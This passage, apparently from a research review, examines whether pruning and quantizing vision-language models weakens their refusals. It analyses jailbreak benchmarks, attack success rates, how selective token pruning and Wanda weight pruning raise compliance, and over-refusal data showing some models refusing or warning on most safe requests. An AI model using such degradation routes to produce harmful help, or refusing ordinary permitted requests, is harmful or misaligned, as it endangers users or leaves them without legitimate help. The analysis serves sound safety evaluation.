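The measure itself is still a likely cause of much of the gap. One example item in VHELM asks for steps to market a product, which the image shows to be a fake weight-loss pill. A model could write a polite and detailed marketing plan without using abusive language. The researchers nevertheless concluded from the toxic fractions that VLMs refuse to follow harmful instructions. Their data don't support this, because refusals, irrelevant text and polite help with harmful requests would all produce a low toxic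 fraction.

*VSCBench* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied two measures to the same models and the same unsafe requests about pornographic images. It recorded how often each model responded safely, by refusing or warning, and how often a classifier for sexually explicit text labelled the response toxic. Gemini 1.5 Pro responded safely to 6.3% of the requests and LLaVA-v1.6-13B to 5.3%, so the two failed about equally often. But the classifier labelled 68.7% of Gemini's responses toxic, against 32.3% of LLaVA's. In one example, the smaller LLaVA-v1.6-7B described an image neutrally, while Gemini described it as erotic. For LLaVA-v1.6-13B, counting only toxic responses would have missed nearly two thirds of those that the other measure counts as unsafe.

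The toxic fraction is especially unsuitable for testing compression. If the baseline scores 0 on 1,000 requests and the compressed variant scores 0.003, they differ by only three responses. The compressed variant could also give harmful help much more often than the baseline, and both could still score 0 if the responses were polite.

Even studies that measure harmful compliance can report different rates for the same model on the same benchmark. In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) tested a method that weakens the units inside a VLM most associated with toxic output. Before they applied it, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a harmful-response rate of 44% on MM-SafetyBench items that combine a generated picture with text in the image. Liu and colleagues had reported an ASR of 72% for this model with such images.

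The two studies differ most in the five political and professional scenarios, where the average rate was 99% in the earlier study and 40% in the later one. In the eight plainly harmful scenarios, the averages were 56% and 46%. The later study's judge may have overlooked the benchmark's special rules on political opinions and disclaimers, which would make the rates in those five scenarios much lower. This is only a guess, because the study used GPT-4 with the benchmark's own instructions and had people check the labels. Some of the difference must also come from the later study's small sample of 313 items, about 25 per scenario.

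### When a model refuses too much

A model that refuses every request has a harmful-response rate of 0% but is useless. Benchmarks that contain only harmful requests can't distinguish such a model from one that refuses only harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues put a short instruction before each request, telling the model to refuse if the question was unsafe. On a smaller, 504-item version of MM-SafetyBench, this lowered the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 77% to 16%. The test doesn't measure how many harmless requests the model would now refuse as well.

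The SGM experiments have the same limit. ECSO, one of the defences compared, has the model check its own response. If the response seems unsafe, ECSO replaces the picture with a written description and the model answers again. ECSO lowered the harmful-response rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 44% to 15% and raised its average refusal rate from 0.6% to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues present the refusals as a weakness of ECSO and warn of over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. But a model should refuse most of the requests in MM-SafetyBench. ECSO may well over-refuse, but only a test with harmless requests could show it.

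VSCBench contains such requests. Half of its 3,600 items pair one question with two similar images, one safe and one unsafe. For example, a question about a mushroom might come with a picture of an edible species or a poisonous one. These come close to matched benign pairs, but Geng and colleagues found the images through a web search, so the two may differ in other ways. The other half adapts 450 questions from XSTest, a text-only set, turning each into four items with images. Some XSTest questions are harmless but contain alarming words, such as one that asks how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program.

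They calculate one accuracy for each kind of request:

accuracy on safe requests = safe requests answered without a refusal or warning / all safe requests

accuracy on unsafe requests = unsafe requests met with a refusal or warning / all unsafe requests.

A model that refuses everything scores 0% on the safe requests and 100% on the unsafe ones. The table shows results on XSTest items for five models, all from 2024. The VLGuard and SPA-VL models are open VLMs that researchers trained further for safety.

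| Model | Accuracy on unsafe requests | Accuracy on safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.7% | 56.2% |
| SPA-VL (PPO version) | 94.8% | 19.7% |
| VLGuard (7B) | 93.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 87.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 55.5% | 88.3% |

SPA-VL did almost as well as Claude on the unsafe requests and much better than GPT-4o, but it also refused or added a warning to 80% of the safe requests. Its accuracies on the safe and unsafe requests average 57%, not far above the 50% that a model would get by refusing everything. Claude was also too cautious, though less so. Even on the items with similar images, it refused or added a warning to 32% of the safe requests.

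These figures probably overstate over-refusal, because a warning counts the same as a refusal. If a model fully answers a safe question but adds a warning, the response counts as an error. On unsafe requests, however, a response that warns the user and then gives harmful help counts as correct. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a response can do both.

A test for over-refusal also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. No model refused more than 3% of the harmless instructions in MemeSafetyBench when the meme was included, and LLaVA-1.6-7B refused less than 1%. The same LLaVA version refused or warned on 12% of the safe XSTest items. Some of that difference comes from counting warnings as well as refusals, but models rarely refuse ordinary harmless requests, so a test made up of them would miss most over-refusal.

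Matched harmless requests help explain why a compressed model's refusal rate on harmful requests differs from its baseline's. Suppose the compressed model refuses 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests. If it also refuses 10 points more of the matched harmless ones, it has become more inclined to refuse in general. If its refusal rate on the harmless requests stays the same, it has become better at telling the two apart.

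A model's harmful-response rate can also fall because the model writes very little. Wang and colleagues' SGM study compared two ways of choosing which internal units to weaken in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one based on text alone and the other on images with text. Both lowered the harmful-response rate to 6%, but the text-based method produced 161 responses shorter than 50 tokens out of 313, compared with 3 for the other method. It also kept 79% of the model's score on a general test of image understanding, compared with 93% for the other method.

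### Severity, frequency and added harm

To estimate the damage a model might do, one would need three quantities for each type of request:

expected harm = sum over all types of (f × p × d),

where f is how often users make such requests, p is the probability of a harmful response, and d is the damage that one such response adds. A benchmark estimates only p, and an overall rate averages it over whatever mix of requests the benchmark happens to contain.

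Two models with the same overall harmful-response rate can differ greatly in the harm they cause. Suppose a test has equal numbers of minor and serious requests. The baseline model responds harmfully to 10% of each, and its compressed variant to 5% of the minor requests and 15% of the serious ones, so both have an overall rate of 10%. In real use, serious requests make up 1% of harmful requests, and a harmful response to one does 1,000 units of damage, compared with 1 unit for a minor request. The expected harm per harmful request is then 0.99 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 1.10 units for the baseline and 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.15 × 1,000 = 1.55 units for the variant, or 41% more.

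Some studies grade responses. Ren and colleagues rate each one from 1 to 5 for how specific and helpful it is, then rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. On a dataset with images altered to bypass safety training, InternVL2.5 complied with 2% of the requests, and those responses averaged 0.90. LLaVA-1.5 complied with 19%, and those responses averaged 0.71. InternVL2.5's average may rest on very few responses.

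This kind of score measures how well the response serves the request, which is only part of severity. An excellent response to a request for a mild insult does little harm, and answering some requests may do none. For example, FigStep includes a question about remedies for high blood pressure, and LLaVA-1.5 responded by recommending lifestyle changes. Ren and colleagues argue that neither the question nor the response is harmful. When they removed such requests for professional advice from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, both the ASR and the average score fell.

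It is even harder to learn from a benchmark how often people make harmful requests. The average ASR in MM-SafetyBench gives every scenario the same weight, so 44 questions about malware count as much as 167 about financial advice. Weighting every question equally would change the result for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 72.1% to about 72.8%. The two averages happen to be close, but neither reflects how often people ask about these topics. MemeSafetyBench can't show this either, because it pairs real memes with artificial instructions.

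The damage a response adds also depends on what the user could have found without the model. Repeating a page from a public encyclopedia adds little, even if a judge labels the text harmful. Adapting that information to the user's situation, or correcting the user's mistakes, may add much more. To measure this, researchers would have to compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine, and no benchmark described here makes this comparison. *VHELM* acknowledges that further work has to establish how benchmark scores relate to real-world impact.

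## The view that compression weakens safety

Compression methods remove parts of a model, or of its input, that seem unimportant, and developers usually judge importance on ordinary material, such as general web text. But the model's refusals may depend on the parts removed. A compressed variant could then comply with more harmful requests than its baseline model while captioning pictures and answering questions about as well, and a developer who tested only general performance wouldn't notice.

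The VLM evidence for this view concerns visual token pruning and weight pruning. For quantization, it comes mainly from text-only models.

### Visual token pruning in LLaVA-1.5

Wang and colleagues presented the main study of visual token pruning and safety at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, a VLM from 2023, on MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, both with all its image tokens and with only a quarter of them. They used three text-guided and three vision-centric pruning methods, and removed tokens at random as a control. They also tested two query-based models, LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini.

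The table gives the average ASR on the three benchmarks. Utility is the average score on four tests of general ability with images.

| Method | How it reduces the tokens | Reduction | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | None | 0% | 54.01% | 64.46 |
| Random pruning | By chance | 75% | 52.73% | 63.02 |
| TRIM | Selects by the text | 75% | 62.33% | 63.84 |
| SparseVLM | Selects by the text | 75% | 62.73% | 61.78 |
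| FitPrune | Selects by the text | 75% | 63.14% | 64.26 |
| HiPrune | Selects by the picture | 75% | 59.83% | 63.25 |
| PruMerge | Selects by the picture | 75% | 61.88% | 61.06 |
| FasterVLM | Selects by the picture | 75% | 63.22% | 64.28 |
| LLaVA-MQT | Merges with learned queries | 99.3% | 46.84% | 57.45 |
| LLaVA-Mini | Merges with learned queries | 99.8% | 31.98% | 64.60 |

All six selective methods raised the ASR by 5.8 to 9.2 percentage points, while utility fell by at most 3.4 points. FasterVLM is the clearest case, because it had the highest ASR and lost only 0.2 points of utility. The first eight rows have the same weights and prompts, so any difference between them must come from the image tokens, errors by the judges or chance.

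The increase also appears on each benchmark. For the five selective methods with separate results, the ASR rose by 6.5 to 12.7 points on MM-SafetyBench, 5.6 to 11.4 on FigStep and 1.8 to 7.9 on JailBreakV-28K. The smaller effect on JailBreakV-28K makes sense, since the typed text there often contains the whole request. GPT-4o mini scored the MM-SafetyBench responses, a phrase search followed by GPT-4o mini scored FigStep, and the safety classifier Llama Guard scored JailBreakV-28K. Because the scoring procedures differed, a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

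The tests were fairly small. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/504, 1/500 or 1/280, which suggests the researchers used reduced versions of MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K. HiPrune's increase on JailBreakV-28K is about five responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that selecting tokens based on the text harms safety the most, but the two groups of selective methods differ by only about one point on average.

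### How pruning could amplify harmful content

The explanation that Wang and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. A selective method gives background tokens, such as sky or empty wall, low scores and discards them.
2. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so the attention that went to the background moves to the remaining tokens.
3. In a harmful test item, the remaining tokens include those that show the dangerous object or the written request.
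4. These tokens now influence the response more, and the model complies more often.

To express the second and third steps as a formula, they divide the image tokens into a harmful group and a background group. The density of harmful content is

ρ = S / (S + N),

where S is the sum of exp(q · k) over the harmful tokens and N is the same sum over the background. Here q is a vector for the token that is currently drawing on the image, k is a vector for an image token, and their product is larger the better the two match. Suppose S = 2 and N = 6, so that ρ = 0.25. If pruning removes five sixths of the background's contribution, N falls to 1 and ρ rises to 0.67. Random pruning shrinks both sums in about the same proportion. With a quarter of each left, ρ is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5), which is still 0.25. The formula thus predicts that selective pruning raises the ASR and random pruning doesn't, as in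 the table above.

The formula leaves out the text tokens, which also receive attention. Wang and colleagues say that including them wouldn't change the main conclusion. Including them wouldn't reverse the effect, but it could make the effect much smaller. In the deeper layers of several LLaVA models, Zhang and colleagues found that more than 80% of the attention went to the user's instruction. If the text adds 32 to the denominator in the example, the harmful tokens' share of all attention rises from 5% (2/40) before pruning to 5.7% (2/35) afterwards. The effect may be larger in the early layers, where the text tokens attend more to the image.

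The fourth step also needs its own argument, because more attention to a weapon or a written threat could just as well help a model recognise the danger and refuse. Wang and colleagues treat a successful attack as a form of instruction following, in which the model must understand the image before it can comply. That is plausible for LLaVA-1.5, which has little safety training. A VLM trained to refuse harmful images might instead refuse when it understands the image better, but the study didn't test such a model.

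### Attention entropy and the temperature test

To measure how concentrated the attention is, the researchers used its entropy,

H = −Σ α log α,

where α is the share of the image attention that one token receives. Entropy is high when many tokens share the attention and low when a few receive most of it. Assuming natural logarithms, an entropy of 3.39 is what a model would have if it divided its attention evenly among about 30 tokens. The third column converts the other values in the same way.

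| Method | Attention entropy | Equivalent number of tokens | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 3.39 | 30 | 54.01% |
| Random pruning | 3.20 | 25 | 52.73% |
| HiPrune | 2.79 | 16 | 59.83% |
| FasterVLM | 2.74 | 15 | 63.22% |
| SparseVLM | 2.64 | 14 | 62.73% |
| PruMerge | 2.51 | 12 | 61.88% |
| TRIM | 2.31 | 10 | 62.33% |
| FitPrune | 2.21 | 9 | 63.14% |

The six selective methods have lower entropy and a higher ASR than the baseline model and random pruning, as the explanation predicts. But the relation is weak among the six. FasterVLM has the highest ASR but the second-highest entropy, and TRIM concentrates attention far more than FasterVLM but has a slightly lower ASR. Something else about selective pruning could therefore cause both the concentrated attention and the harmful responses.

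The temperature test comes closer to showing cause and effect, because Wang and colleagues changed the concentration directly. They kept the tokens that TRIM selects and divided the attention scores of the image tokens by a number τ, the temperature, before converting them into shares. A higher temperature evens out the shares. For example, two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 receive 88% and 12% of the attention at τ = 1, but 73% and 27% at τ = 2. When they lowered τ from 1.9 to 1.0, its normal value, the entropy fell from 2.8 to 2.3 and the ASR on MM-SafetyBench rose from 58% to 65%.

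They attribute this to concentration alone, since accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with images, stayed between 60% and 69%. But that nine-point range is wider than the seven-point change in the ASR. TRIM scores 69.46% on ScienceQA at the normal temperature, so the lowest accuracy must come from a higher temperature. ScienceQA also depends little on the image. In another experiment from the same study, removing the foreground of the pictures lowered accuracy only from 69.56% to 65.25%, so a fall to 60% is a sign of considerable damage. Evening out the attention may have reduced harmful responses partly because the model understood the images less well.

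### Background removal, random pruning and merged tokens

As part of a second attempt to test the mechanism directly, Wang and colleagues removed either the foreground or the background of the MM-SafetyBench images. Without the foreground, the attack success rate fell from 59.37% to 50.00%. Without the background, it rose to 65.87%, and accuracy on ScienceQA was 69.46%.

Both background figures match the TRIM results to two decimal places. The researchers may have used TRIM to remove the background, or copied its results into the new table. Two separate experiments could also have matched by chance, but that is unlikely. Until the researchers explain the match, the background result shouldn't count as further evidence that losing the background makes the model less safe. The foreground result doesn't have this problem, but it mostly shows that a model complies less often when it can't see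 what the request is about.

Random pruning is a useful control because it shows that losing three quarters of the tokens doesn't raise the ASR by itself. It is imperfect because it removes parts of the harmful content as well as the background. On MM-SafetyBench, its ASR fell from 60.12% at a pruning rate of 50% to 58.33% at 70%, 55.56% at 80%, 52.18% at 90% and 34.92% at 99%, which leaves about six of the 576 tokens. With so few tokens, a model can't read a written request or recognise most objects, so the fall at 99% is a loss of ability. Some of the same loss may already have lowered the ASR at 75% and hidden a small increase from other causes.

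Selective methods keep more of the content that the model needs. Their ASR may be higher simply because the pruned variant, with fewer distractions, follows instructions in images more reliably, whether they are harmful or not. TRIM scored slightly better than the baseline on one of the four utility tests (66.92 against 64.60 on MMBench), though worse on others. If this explanation is right, the higher ASR would still be a safety problem, but the variant wouldn't have become less cautious. Testing it on harmless instructions in the same format could show whether it completes more of those too.

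One example in the study suggests a different cause. The image concerned military combat vehicles, and the typed text asked for the steps of the activity shown. The TRIM variant listed general stages of product development, such as research, design and testing. The researchers present this as a successful attack, although the excerpt they print contains nothing specific to weapons. After their repair, the model named the vehicles and refused. The pruned variant may have failed to notice what the product was, which would be nearly the opposite of paying too much attention to harmful content. One example can't show how common this is.

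The query-based models provide the weakest evidence for this view. Wang and colleagues attribute these models' lower ASRs to balanced attention, because the models merge harmful and harmless tokens instead of discarding the harmless ones. But both models were trained differently from LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-MQT also scored seven points lower on utility, so it may have understood fewer requests.

LLaVA-Mini doesn't fit the entropy argument either. It passes a single image token to the language model, so that token receives all the attention that goes to the image. Its entropy by the formula above is therefore zero, yet it had the lowest ASR in the study. The balanced attention that the researchers illustrate presumably belongs to the earlier step that merges the 576 tokens. A fair test would compare LLaVA-Mini with a model trained the same way but without the merging.

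### Repairing a pruned VLM

Safety-Aware Pruning (SAP), the repair that Wang and colleagues propose, tries to undo the concentration while the model is responding. It needs no training. It first gives each remaining image token a danger score:

danger score = average attention from the text × (1 − cosine similarity to a safety vector).

The safety vector consists of the model's internal values for an instruction to answer safely. A token scores highly if it receives much attention and points in a different direction from that vector. SAP marks the ten highest-scoring tokens. It then randomly samples discarded tokens, equal in number to 10% of those kept (about 14 if 144 are kept), and replaces the least important kept tokens with them. Finally, it cuts the attention to each marked token by 60%, for example from 10% to 4%, and divides the removed attention equally among the restored tokens.

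SAP lowered the average ASR of all five repaired methods to between 44.78% and 50.19%, and changed utility by about 2% at most. It kept nearly all the speed gained by pruning. On the researchers' hardware, LLaVA-1.5 took 94 milliseconds without pruning, 56 with TRIM, and 57 with TRIM and SAP.

These results only partly support the explanation. If pruning raised the ASR only by removing the background, restoring some background should help by itself. Restoring 14 tokens lowered TRIM's ASR on MM-SafetyBench only from 65.87% to 63.89%, or about ten responses, though 14 tokens are a small part of what TRIM discards. Reallocating attention without restoring tokens lowered the ASR to 53.57%, and doing both lowered it to 52.78%. This is below the baseline model's 59.37%, so SAP does more than reverse the effect of pruning. It reduces the influence of whatever the text attends to most, which might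 also lower the ASR of a model with all its image tokens.

The researchers didn't test SAP on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so part of the gain could be over-refusal. The 62% reduction in their abstract comes from a stronger version of SAP, which treats the typed text in the same way. This version lowered FasterVLM's ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 72.02% to 10.32%, a fall of about 62 percentage points, while the ordinary version lowered it only to 54.56%. They report no utility scores for the stronger version, although reducing attention to the user's words could easily make a model less useful.

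### Weight pruning in six VLMs

Weight pruning offers a more direct reason to expect a loss of safety, because the weights that Wanda removes depend on the calibration set. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the norm of its input, then removes weights with low scores. Suppose a weight of 0.5 helps the model refuse, and its input has norm 1 on harmless requests and 20 on harmful ones. The weight would score 0.5 on a harmless calibration set and 10 on a harmful one, so a developer who calibrates only with harmless examples will probably remove it.

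Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, tested whether this happens in practice on six VLMs with 7 to 11 billion weights. Five of the models date from 2024 and the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, from 2025. They removed half of the language-model weights in each and left the vision encoder and connector unchanged. For calibration, they used up to 128 harmless image-instruction pairs from VLGuard. They then measured the ASR on 500 items from SafeBench and 468 harmful items from Ch³Ef, two multimodal safety benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a classifier that takes text and images, labelled each response as safe or unsafe.

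| Model | ASR, baseline | ASR, pruned | ASR, repaired | Utility, baseline | Utility, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.88% | 14.47% | 11.02% | 90.76 | 88.56 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.77% | 22.24% | 16.78% | 85.92 | 76.10 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.69% | 8.98% | 7.93% | 76.44 | 67.39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.85% | 17.71% | 16.99% | 75.92 | 70.66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.69% | 17.60% | 14.57% | 70.21 | 65.17 |
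| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.30% | 18.12% | 17.09% | 71.06 | 64.98 |

The ASR rose in every model, by between 2.8 and 15.5 points. Qwen2.5-VL best supports this view, because its ASR rose more than sevenfold while its average score on two tests of image and document understanding fell by only 2.2 points. In the three LLaVA-NeXT models, utility fell by more points than the ASR rose, so pruning didn't harm safety disproportionately as it did in Qwen2.5-VL.

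The effect on safety also depends on the pruning method. On Qwen2.5-VL, Li and colleagues compared Wanda with SNIP, which estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's prediction error, and SparseGPT, which estimates how much it would change a layer's output. The ASR was 6.36% with SNIP and 3.10% with SparseGPT, though SparseGPT left the model with the lowest utility (87.26). Removing half the weights therefore does not always cause an increase as large as Wanda's.

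Heavier Wanda pruning of Qwen2-VL raised the ASR from 10.69% with 40% of the weights removed to 22.24% with 50% and 27.05% with 60%. Utility fell from 82.79 to 76.10 and then to 48.17. The model with 60% removed had lost much of its general ability but still gave more unsafe responses than the other two, whereas under extreme token pruning the ASR fell sharply along with utility.

Llama Guard 3 Vision didn't check whether responses were coherent or were refusals. If it labels incoherent output as safe, the figures may understate how often readable responses were harmful. The paper includes one example, in which the baseline refused a request about investment fraud and the pruned model wrote fluent instructions.

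Their repair, Hierarchical Safety Realignment, returns a few of the removed weights to the model in two stages. The first stage identifies which attention heads, the parallel units that calculate attention within each layer, matter for safety. It does this by nearly switching off each head in turn and measuring how much the model's processing of harmful requests changes. The second stage searches the most important heads for removed weights that score highly on examples of correct refusals. It restores only those that also score fairly high on harmless examples, to protect general performance.

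Li and colleagues measure the repair by the share of the lost safety that it recovers:

share recovered = (ASR pruned − ASR repaired) / (ASR pruned − ASR baseline).

For Qwen2.5-VL with Wanda, this share is (14.47 − 11.02) / (14.47 − 1.88) = 27.4%, from restoring only about two of every million removed weights. Across the six models, the share ranged from 15% to slightly over 100%. The effect of such a small change supports the idea that Wanda removes weights important for refusals. The researchers don't report restoring the same number of randomly chosen weights, which would be the obvious control. They did restore whole heads in Qwen2.5-VL, which returned about 650 times as many weights, but the ASR on SafeBench was 9.4%, no better than the 9.0% from restoring only the selected weights.

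They also pruned two text-only models with Wanda, again removing half the weights. On 100 harmful text requests, the ASR rose from 0% to 6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 23% for Llama 3.1 8B. At least some of the damage therefore doesn't depend on images.

### Quantization of text-only models

The language model holds most of a VLM's weights, so if quantizing it weakens its safety, the whole VLM could become less safe, especially for typed requests. The studies below are all text-only, so they can't show what happens when the harmful request is in an image.

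In June 2026, Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 versions of six text-only models from 2023 and 2024. The aim was to find out whether developers can skip safety tests if a quantized model still writes well. The main measure of quality was BERTScore, which compares a response with a reference text by meaning. Kadadekar used the term "hidden-danger" for a version whose quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline, or improved, while its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the 11 versions quantized to four bits with AWQ or GPTQ met this definition:

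| Text-only model | Method | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |

A developer who looked only at quality could have approved any of these versions. But the size of the losses depends on how the study scored refusals, and its description of the scoring is confusing. The study names the language model Gemma 3 12B as the primary judge, yet the largest changes measured with that judge are 56.82 points for AWQ and 51.36 for GPTQ, smaller than the largest losses in the table. So the table can't use the judge's labels throughout. It probably uses the study's other measure, a search for refusal phrases.

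The two measures can disagree by up to 65 points, as they do for one version of Mistral 7B. A phrase search misses refusals with unusual wording, and quantization may have changed the wording, since the remaining refusals began in more varied ways in versions that lost more of them. The choice of measure also affects at least one classification. A three-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B counts as hidden-danger because of a 13.64-point loss, but no three-bit version in the study changed by more than 8.18 points according to the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 responses as a check and agreed with Gemma on 89.9%. Kadadekar reports that the relabelling changed none of the hidden-danger classifications, which is hard to reconcile with the three-bit figures.

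A second problem is that the versions ran on different software. Kadadekar ran the AWQ versions with AutoAWQ, the GPTQ versions with AutoGPTQ, and versions in a third format, GGUF, with Ollama. Input to a chat model normally needs a template, a set of markers that show where the user's message begins and ends, and the model may refuse less often without it. Ollama normally adds the template automatically, but researchers have to add it themselves with the other two programs. The paper doesn't mention chat templates. The number of versions in each format suggests that the baselines were GGUF files. If so, the AWQ and GPTQ versions differed from their baselines in software as well as weights.

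Rounding the weights of Llama 3.2 1B with either AWQ or GPTQ seems to have raised its BERTScore by more than 8 points, and rounding errors rarely improve a model that much. A difference in the prompt format could explain both the higher scores and the lost refusals. None of the six GGUF versions at about four bits changed the model's judged refusal rate by more than 2.73 points, so four-bit storage alone doesn't cause losses of 50 points. AWQ and GPTQ may still damage refusals more than GGUF does, but testing that would require running all three formats with the same software and template.

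Kadadekar also proposes a quick screening test based on changes in the wording and length of refusals. It flagged all ten versions with hidden or nearly hidden losses and classed 23 of the 45 quantized versions as low-risk. The test's weights and cut-offs came from the same data, so it may do worse on other models.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar question about matching conditions. This text-only study tests quantized versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, and Gemma-7B-Instruct, from 2024. It reports an ASR of 42.4% for Llama quantized to four bits with AWQ, against 0.3% for the baseline, but these figures come from different tests. The 42.4% was measured under a decoding attack, which looks for sampling settings under which the model complies, while the 0.3% was measured without this attack.

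They also give results for both models under the same settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. Top-k limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p.

| Sampling setting | Baseline Llama 2 | AWQ, 4 bits | AWQ with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 37.1% | 30.6% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 30.3% | 25.7% |
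| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 38.2% | 26.4% |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 35.0% | 18.4% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 35.5% | 23.8% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 42.4% | 25.0% |

Under matched settings, AWQ raised Llama's ASR by between 4.5 and 17.3 points, far less than the 42 points suggested by the mismatched figures. Gemma's ASR rose by between 5.7 and 7.5 points. These increases are still substantial, and they appear in both models under all six settings. Oddly, storing Llama's weights with eight bits raised its ASR almost as much, by 3.4 to 15.9 points. Eight-bit rounding errors are much smaller, so one would expect a clearer difference if rounding were the only cause.

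Chen and colleagues also tested three methods that train the model further as part of quantization (AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA). When this training used ten harmful examples, the four-bit versions of Llama had ASRs of 71.2% to 85.3%. The unquantized model reached 50.0% after training on such examples, so the examples themselves caused much of the loss of safety. With 100 harmful examples, the ASRs were 81.9% to 95.7% for the quantized versions and 80.3% for the unquantized model. Training on harmless conversations led to ASRs of 16.9% to 42.3%, but the researchers give no result for an unquantized model trained the same way, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from quantization and how much from training.

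The repair that gives the study its name has two versions. The usual version gives the original and quantized models the same prompts and trains the quantized model to prefer the original's responses, updating only the weights that seem most important for safety. After harmless training, this left the four-bit Llama with an ASR of 1.8%. For AWQ, the researchers instead kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and quantized the rest, which brought the ASR to within 1.3 points of the baseline under every setting (last column of the table). This is good evidence that changes to the weights caused the losses, but it may not show much about which weights matter. If the study's default of treating 60% of all weights as safety-critical applied here, the repaired model used an average of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight rather than four.

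Most quantization methods aim to keep the model's output on ordinary text close to the original. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, another text-only study, that this objective gives safety too little weight because safety training changes only some of a model's output. They stored both weights and activations in four bits, which degrades a model more than quantizing the weights alone. With OSTQuant, one of the better existing methods, Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.7 points on general tasks (from 68.0% to 65.3%) and 5.1 points on the safety test (from 62.6% to 57.5%).

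Their own method starts from OSTQuant but optimises the quantized model's predictions to be closer to those of the safety-trained model and further from those of the same model before safety training. This raised the score on SafetyBench, which measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions about safety, to 60.1%, with general performance about the same as before. However, a model can choose the safe answer to a multiple-choice question and still comply with a harmful request, so these scores are weaker evidence about refusals than the matched comparisons from *Q-resafe*.

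## The view that compression leaves safety intact or improves it

Compression may remove some of the detail that lets a harmful request succeed. Removing an image token that the language model can't interpret properly could stop it from interfering with a refusal. An attack tuned to a model's exact weights could fail after quantization changes them. Even without these benefits, a compressed variant that computes nearly the same outputs as its baseline should refuse nearly the same requests.

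The best VLM evidence for an improvement comes from a form of visual token pruning. For quantization, most of the evidence is again text-only.

### Ranking image tokens by distance from the text

In July 2026, Gu and colleagues turned their hypothesis about badly matched image tokens into a pruning method, OOD-VTP (out-of-distribution visual token pruning). It gives each image token v a distance from the text:

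D(v) = min over t in S of (−a(t, v)),

where a(t, v) is the attention that text token t gives to v, averaged over the attention heads in one layer, and S is the second half of the text tokens. Later text tokens can draw on everything before them, so they should contain the most information about the image.

At a chosen layer, OOD-VTP discards the 25%, 50% or 75% of image tokens with the largest distances, and the later layers run without them. The method keeps an image token if even one text token in S attends to it strongly. Suppose S has only two text tokens, which give image token A 5% and 0% of their attention and image token B 3% each. The distances are −0.05 for A and −0.03 for B, so the method discards B first, although B receives more attention in total.

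A large distance therefore only means that a token gets little attention from the text. A patch of empty background may get little attention because it is irrelevant, even if the connector converted it perfectly. The researchers separately compared the directions of the tokens' vectors in three layers and found that the discarded tokens were less similar to the text. That fits their hypothesis, but irrelevant patches would probably be less similar too.

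### Refusals in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision

Gu and colleagues report two metrics, the refuse-to-answer rate (RAR) and the harmless output rate (HOR):

RAR = responses containing a phrase similar to "I am sorry" / all responses

HOR = responses with a score of 1 / all responses.

GPT-5 mini assigns the scores for HOR. A score of 0 means the tested model misunderstood the request and wrote something irrelevant, 1 means it declined or steered towards something permitted, 2 means it gave a warning or general information, and 5 means it fully complied. Despite its name, HOR doesn't count harmless responses scored 0 or 2, so an HOR of 50% doesn't mean the other half were harmful.

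They tested the 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-VL (2025) and LLaVA-OneVision (2024) on three benchmarks. SafeBench is the 500-item FigStep dataset. HADES has 750 items that combine harmful words, a generated picture and an image designed to provoke compliance. The third is MM-SafetyBench. The table gives the averages over all three:

| Method | What it does to the image tokens | RAR, Qwen | HOR, Qwen | RAR, LLaVA | HOR, LLaVA |
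|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | Nothing | 20.38% | 39.97% | 15.47% | 26.13% |
| FastV | Keeps those the last text token attends to most | 22.68% | 39.83% | 16.75% | 27.45% |
| PDrop | Discards them in stages | 21.10% | 39.14% | 11.77% | 23.64% |
| Average pooling | Averages neighbouring tokens | 19.76% | 39.27% | 21.30% | 31.89% |
| VTW | Discards all of them after a certain layer | 21.82% | 32.01% | 18.60% | 21.90% |
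| OOD-VTP | Discards those furthest from the text | 33.67% | 50.09% | 24.43% | 32.76% |

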